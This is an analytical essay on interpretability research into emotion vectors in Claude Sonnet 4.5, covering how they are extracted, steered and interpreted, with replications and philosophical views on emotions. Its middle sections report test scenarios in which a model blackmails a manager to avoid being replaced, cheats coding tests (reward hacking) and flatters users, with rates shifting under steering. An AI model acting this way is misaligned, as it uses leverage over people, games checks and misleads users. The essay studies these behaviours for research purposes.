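A familiar emotion word carries the opposite risk from a coined word, because readers already associate so much with it. If an interpreter labels a direction "desperate", people will expect the model to take risks and perhaps to suffer. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic attached 171 emotion words to directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how active the directions were on new text, steered the model with them, and compared their arrangement with human ratings. Their study therefore provides some data for most of the tests an interpreter could apply to a label.

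### Extracting the vectors

For each word, the researchers had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's fence, about a character who feels the emotion. That makes 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and did the following at each layer:

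1. They averaged the activations over all the stories for an emotion e, starting from the 50th token of each story, when the emotion should be apparent. Call the result mₑ.
2. They subtracted m̄, the average across emotions, which removes whatever all the stories share.
3. They ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions p₁, …, p_K that account for half the variation in those activations, and removed them.

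The result is the emotion vector

vₑ = (mₑ − m̄) − Σ [(mₑ − m̄)·pₖ] pₖ

Most of the reported readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the second step also cancels out the topics. But it can't cancel out circumstances that the model invented to suit the emotion. In one "desperate" story, a childhood friend no longer remembers the main character. The model added that the main character has lost his job, that his wife left him last month and that he is about to be arrested. If desperate characters usually have few options left, the vector may encode their predicament as well as their emotion. Similarly, a vector from stories about frightened people may partly encode racing hearts and sweaty palms.

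### Reading the vectors on new text

In a large collection of other documents, the passages that most strongly activated each vector illustrated the emotion in its label. The researchers also wrote 12 messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone with an eviction notice and no savings. The activations just before the model's answer generally matched the vector for the intended emotion better than any other vector. The "loving" vector was active on all 12 messages, including one from someone furious with a coworker. Sofroniew and colleagues relate this to the assistant's tendency to answer with empathy.

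These results don't rule out that the vectors track the vocabulary of emotional prose. Barenholtz, who distinguished twelve emotions with static word vectors, also built a direction for each emotion from the vector of the emotion word alone. These directions separated each emotion's stories from the rest with a score of 0.75 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. In a collection of comments written by people, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score of the directions built from stories by only about 0.01. Banning the word "desperate" therefore leaves most of the vocabulary that goes with desperation.

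Prompts in which only a number changes are better evidence. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active. In another, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for more. The early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that changed. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was much more active for the larger dose, although the user was cheerful in both versions. Vocabulary can't explain the difference because the wording is almost identical. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test such prompts.

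### Whose emotion a vector tracks

Nobody in the Tylenol message is afraid, so "the speaker is afraid" is the wrong label for the vector. To find a better one, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts where a good answer would differ in emotional tone from the user's message. Readings at the end of the message and just before the answer were barely correlated (0.11). The reading just before the answer correlated more strongly with the emotion in the answer's first 20 tokens (0.87) than the reading at the end of the message did (0.59).

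The vectors also aren't specific to one character. If a text describes two people with different emotions and later refers back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion becomes active again. When the researchers extracted new directions from dialogues, they found one set for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. The two directions for each emotion were nearly perpendicular. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar directions, so neither set is specific to the assistant.

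The researchers conclude that the vectors are local, meaning they encode the emotion most relevant to the text the model is about to produce. To look for a lasting emotional state, they also trained a probe on dialogues in which a speaker showed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. On held-out dialogues, the probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the condition, with chance at 6.7%. But the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in another form, such as information that attention heads retrieve from earlier in the conversation.

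This matters to anyone who wants to use the vectors to monitor a model. In one test scenario, described below, a manager begs a colleague by email to keep his affair secret. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the "desperate" vector was active when the model read that email and again when it reasoned about its own situation, so an alarm based on the vector alone would go off both times.

### Steering the model's preferences

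To find out whether the model uses the vectors, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two in every pair, in both orders, which made 4,032 questions. They turned the choices into ratings with the Elo system, which ranks chess players by their results against each other. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Across the 64 activities, the rating had a correlation of 0.71 with how strongly the "blissful" vector was active and −0.74 with how strongly the "hostile" vector was.

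The researchers then steered on the words describing half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over a rival half the time would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the vector's original correlation with preference.

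However, the steering was very strong, with added vectors half as long as a typical activation list at that layer. When the researchers asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people and steered with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it didn't mention fraud and described spreading happiness instead. Ratings may therefore have risen partly because the model no longer represented the activity correctly. The researchers note that strong steering may degrade the model's perception of what it reads.

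The correlation of 0.85 is also weaker support for the individual labels than it seems. Suppose each vector is a sum

vₑ = sₑu + wₑ

where u is a direction for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is), sₑ is the valence of emotion e, and wₑ is whatever is peculiar to that emotion. If the model's preferences depend only on u, steering with vₑ changes them in proportion to sₑ. The emotions with the most extreme sₑ will also tend to have the strongest correlations with preference. The two measures would then agree closely across 35 vectors, even if nothing specific to bliss or hostility affected the model's choices.

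The data partly fit this. A language model rated each emotion word's valence, or how pleasant the emotion is, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vectors were related to preference. Valence therefore accounts for about 58% of the variation. Arousal, the intensity of an emotion, had a weaker negative relation. For preferences, the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant explains much of what the 171 labels explain.

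For "blissful" and "hostile", the correlation with preference was about the same in every layer the researchers examined, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. The correlations alone would not have shown where the model uses the information.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Later experiments studied more complex behaviour with weaker steering. In the blackmail scenario, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns from the emails that another system is about to replace it and that the manager in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

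In the coding experiments, the model has to write programs that pass a set of tests, but it can pass them all only by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. One task requires adding up a list of numbers impossibly fast. All the test lists rise in equal steps, so the model can cheat with a formula that gives wrong answers on other lists.

| Behaviour and steering strength | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
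|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (0.05) | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on the list task (0.05) | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating on seven coding tasks (0.1) | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

A strength of 0.05 is a tenth of the strength in the preference experiment, so confusion is a less likely explanation. The zeros also show that lowering the vector's activity can remove behaviour that the model produces by itself. But subtracting a fixed amount can push the activity below any level the model normally reaches, so mean ablation would test more directly whether the model relies on the vector in ordinary runs.

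Steering towards "desperate" often made the model cheat without any sign of emotion in its written reasoning. Steering away from "calm" had a similar effect on cheating, but the reasoning then contained capital letters and outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." If the "desperate" direction stood for an emotional writing style, steering towards it should change the style first, so cheating in unemotional prose is good evidence against that interpretation.

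The researchers also tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when it isn't warranted. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased it, and steering away from them made the model harsher. In one example, a user says that their paintings predict the future. Without steering, the model politely suggests coincidence and proposes a test. With "loving" at a strength of 0.1, it tells the user that they have a profound gift. With "calm" reduced by the same amount, it swears and urges the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

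### Valence, arousal or a predicament

"Happy", "loving" and "calm" are all pleasant, so valence could explain most of the results on sycophancy. Blackmail is a better test, because the researchers also steered with vectors for which valence and arousal predict different results. The predictions in the table are based on the assumption that unpleasantness and high arousal each encourage blackmail, as the results for "desperate" and "calm" would suggest.

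| Steering | Prediction from valence | Prediction from arousal | Blackmail observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | more | more | more |
| Towards "calm" | less | less | less |
| Towards "happy" | less | more | less |
| Towards "sad" | more | less | less |
| Away from "nervous" | less | less | more |

Sofroniew and colleagues argue that valence alone isn't enough to explain the results, because steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. But blackmail takes planning, so anything that disrupts planning will reduce it. Strong steering towards "angry" reduced it this way, because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

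The result for "nervous" is harder to explain by valence or arousal. Nervousness is unpleasant and intense, so reducing it should have made blackmail rarer if the effect depended on valence, arousal, or the sum of the two. Instead, the model blackmailed more often, and its reasoning showed fewer moral reservations. This suggests that the "nervous" vector represents something like hesitation, which neither valence nor arousal captures.

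Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments do not rule out the rival label Peiris proposed, that the vectors track situations people describe in emotional language. The "desperate" vector became more active when coding tests kept failing, when the model had used up much of its token allowance and when only minutes remained before its replacement. In each case the model was under pressure and had few options left. To separate the two labels, researchers could write some stories about people who stay calm with no options left and others about people who are desperate despite having plenty. They could then extract one direction for the predicament and one for the emotion, and steer the model with each. If only the predicament direction increased cheating, "few options left" would be the better label.

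### Replications in other models

The direction along which the 171 vectors vary most accounts for 26% of their variation and has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The next direction accounts for 15% and has a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Both correlations cover only the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues regard this structure as a sanity check, because they would expect simple word embeddings to show a similar one.

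van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the extraction on two smaller models with public weights, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had each model write nine stories per emotion and ran both models on both collections. The highest correlations with human valence were 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma. Valence therefore recurs in models from different developers, although in different places: it appeared only in the second half of Apertus's layers, while in Gemma it peaked early and then faded.

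Arousal's correlation with human ratings depended on which model had written the stories. With Gemma's stories, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma, but with Apertus's stories it never exceeded 0.21 in either model. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more cues to physical arousal. They did no steering, so their results show what researchers can read from the activations but not whether the models use that information.

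*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It applied the subtraction of means to raw activations, without further processing, in models with up to 10 billion parameters, and found no arrangement by valence in any of them. Apertus and Gemma are similar in size, but van der Ben and colleagues removed the components found in neutral text. That step may explain the different results in small models, although the main findings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 held without it.

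The evidence for specific labels is weaker than for valence. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined a model that had not been trained as an assistant. For 51.5% of the emotion vectors, the strongest activation in a collection of documents fell on a token with no conceptual content, such as formatting, compared with 66.0% for random directions. The vectors therefore did only a little better than chance. At their strongest, the vectors for fear words acted as a single "racing-heart detector". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, an algorithm that sorted the vectors into ten groups put "afraid" with 40 others, including "amazed" and "embarrassed".

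It would also help to know whether the specific emotions add anything once valence is known. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) sets up such a test with eight emotions and 7,417 labelled comments. The baseline is how strongly a model's output favours positive over negative sentiment, and the test is whether readings along the emotion directions improve on it.

### Whether human emotions form natural kinds

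Even a vector that matched the concept of fear perfectly would support only the claim that the model represents fear. The claim that the model has a state of the same kind as human fear also requires human fear to be a natural kind, and philosophers and psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether it is.

In his 1997 book *What Emotions Really Are*, the philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that "emotion" covers several different things. Some emotions, such as sudden fright, are fast, automatic responses that coordinate the face, the body and behaviour. People share these with other animals through common descent, and Griffiths thinks each can be a natural kind. Guilt and envy involve more thought and last longer. Other emotional episodes resemble social roles, which people act out without realising they are following their culture's script.

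On Griffiths's view, "functional emotions" is a poor category for induction, because a finding about "afraid" might not hold for "guilty". A network shares no ancestor with us, so none of its states could be fright if fright is defined by descent. Its states come closest to Griffiths's social roles. Sofroniew and colleagues think the model learned patterns of emotional behaviour from human writing and applies them to the assistant character, which is a little like following a script.

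The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett went further in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006), arguing that even fear and anger are not natural kinds. If they were, the facial expressions, bodily changes and behaviour typical of each should reliably occur together, and she found that they often don't. In her view, the brain constructs each episode of emotion by using learned concepts to interpret sensations that vary mainly in valence and arousal.

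If Barrett is right, the same-kind claim fails in its simple form, because fear isn't a single kind that a network's state could belong to. But her account gives concepts a larger role than Griffiths's does. On her account, people need the concept of fear to construct an episode of fear, so a model that uses the concept has part of what an episode requires. It lacks the bodily sensations that the concept is supposed to interpret. Valence recurs in several models, but a direction that represents pleasantness in text isn't a pleasant sensation.

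The philosopher Andrea Scarantino accepts that everyday emotion categories are too mixed to be natural kinds, but argues that scientists should refine them. "Fear" covers jumping away from a snake and worrying about a pension. A narrower category might support induction where the everyday one doesn't. He also defends a motivational theory of emotion, in which an emotion gives one type of action priority over others.

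Scarantino's approach is the easiest to test on a network. Steering towards "desperate" increased both blackmail and cheating, two very different ways to reach a goal by breaking a rule. During one coding task, the vector's activity rose with repeated failures and fell once the cheating program passed. Both results fit a state that gives the goal priority. Researchers could test this further by interrupting the steered model with an easy, unrelated request. The case for a motivational state would be stronger if the model postponed the request more often than an unsteered model, and other vectors of the same length had no such effect.

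### What "functional emotions" commits anyone to

Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion, and that arise from abstract representations of emotion concepts. This definition is weaker than the same-kind claim, because an accurate simulation of a desperate character would satisfy it even if nothing in the model was desperation. The phrase "functional emotions" suggests a stronger claim, since philosophers often call a state an emotion in the functional sense only if it does what emotions do.

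In *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust defends the functional use of "emotion" by comparing it with "memory". A person's memory can involve an inner experience, but nobody thinks a laptop has one when it retrieves an image from memory. Rust concludes that something like emotion can exist without feelings, although she would prefer another word for it if there were a good one. She hopes models will help explain what emotions do in people, because researchers can manipulate models without the practical and ethical limits on brain experiments.

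The comparison works for memory because people agree that memory stores information for later use. They don't agree on what emotions do, as Rust points out, so it is less clear what a state must do to count as an emotion. One of her examples also goes beyond the evidence. When the model had used much of its token allowance, the "desperate" vector was active and the model decided to be efficient. Rust takes this as a case of the vector usefully guiding behaviour, but the researchers only observed the vector there. Their evidence that it influences behaviour comes from the blackmail and coding experiments, where they steered the model with it.

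Goldenberg and Gross say that emotions must involve interpreting situations flexibly and must reorganise attention, decisions and action, with changes that last for a while. They see partial support for flexible interpretation in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Each vector is an average of activations over 1,200 stories, and that average exists however much the activations differ. The existence of one "afraid" vector therefore doesn't show that the model's states are uniform, which weakens their objection that a consistent vector is unlike variable human fear. To test for uniformity, researchers would have to measure how much the activations vary from one frightening story to the next.

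Their argument from the fixed structure of the model's computation also needs more evidence. How much weight an attention head gives to each earlier token depends on the activations, so the model's attention can narrow even though the structure of its computation is fixed. Researchers could steer the model with "afraid" and measure whether the heads concentrate on threatening parts of a text, whether the model reasons for fewer tokens before it acts, and how long any changes last after steering stops.

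If both changes appeared and lasted, Goldenberg and Gross would have much of the evidence they ask for, and Scarantino would have a candidate for a refined category. Griffiths could still deny that the state was fright, because it does not share fright's ancestry. Barrett could ask which of the many varieties of human fear it should match.
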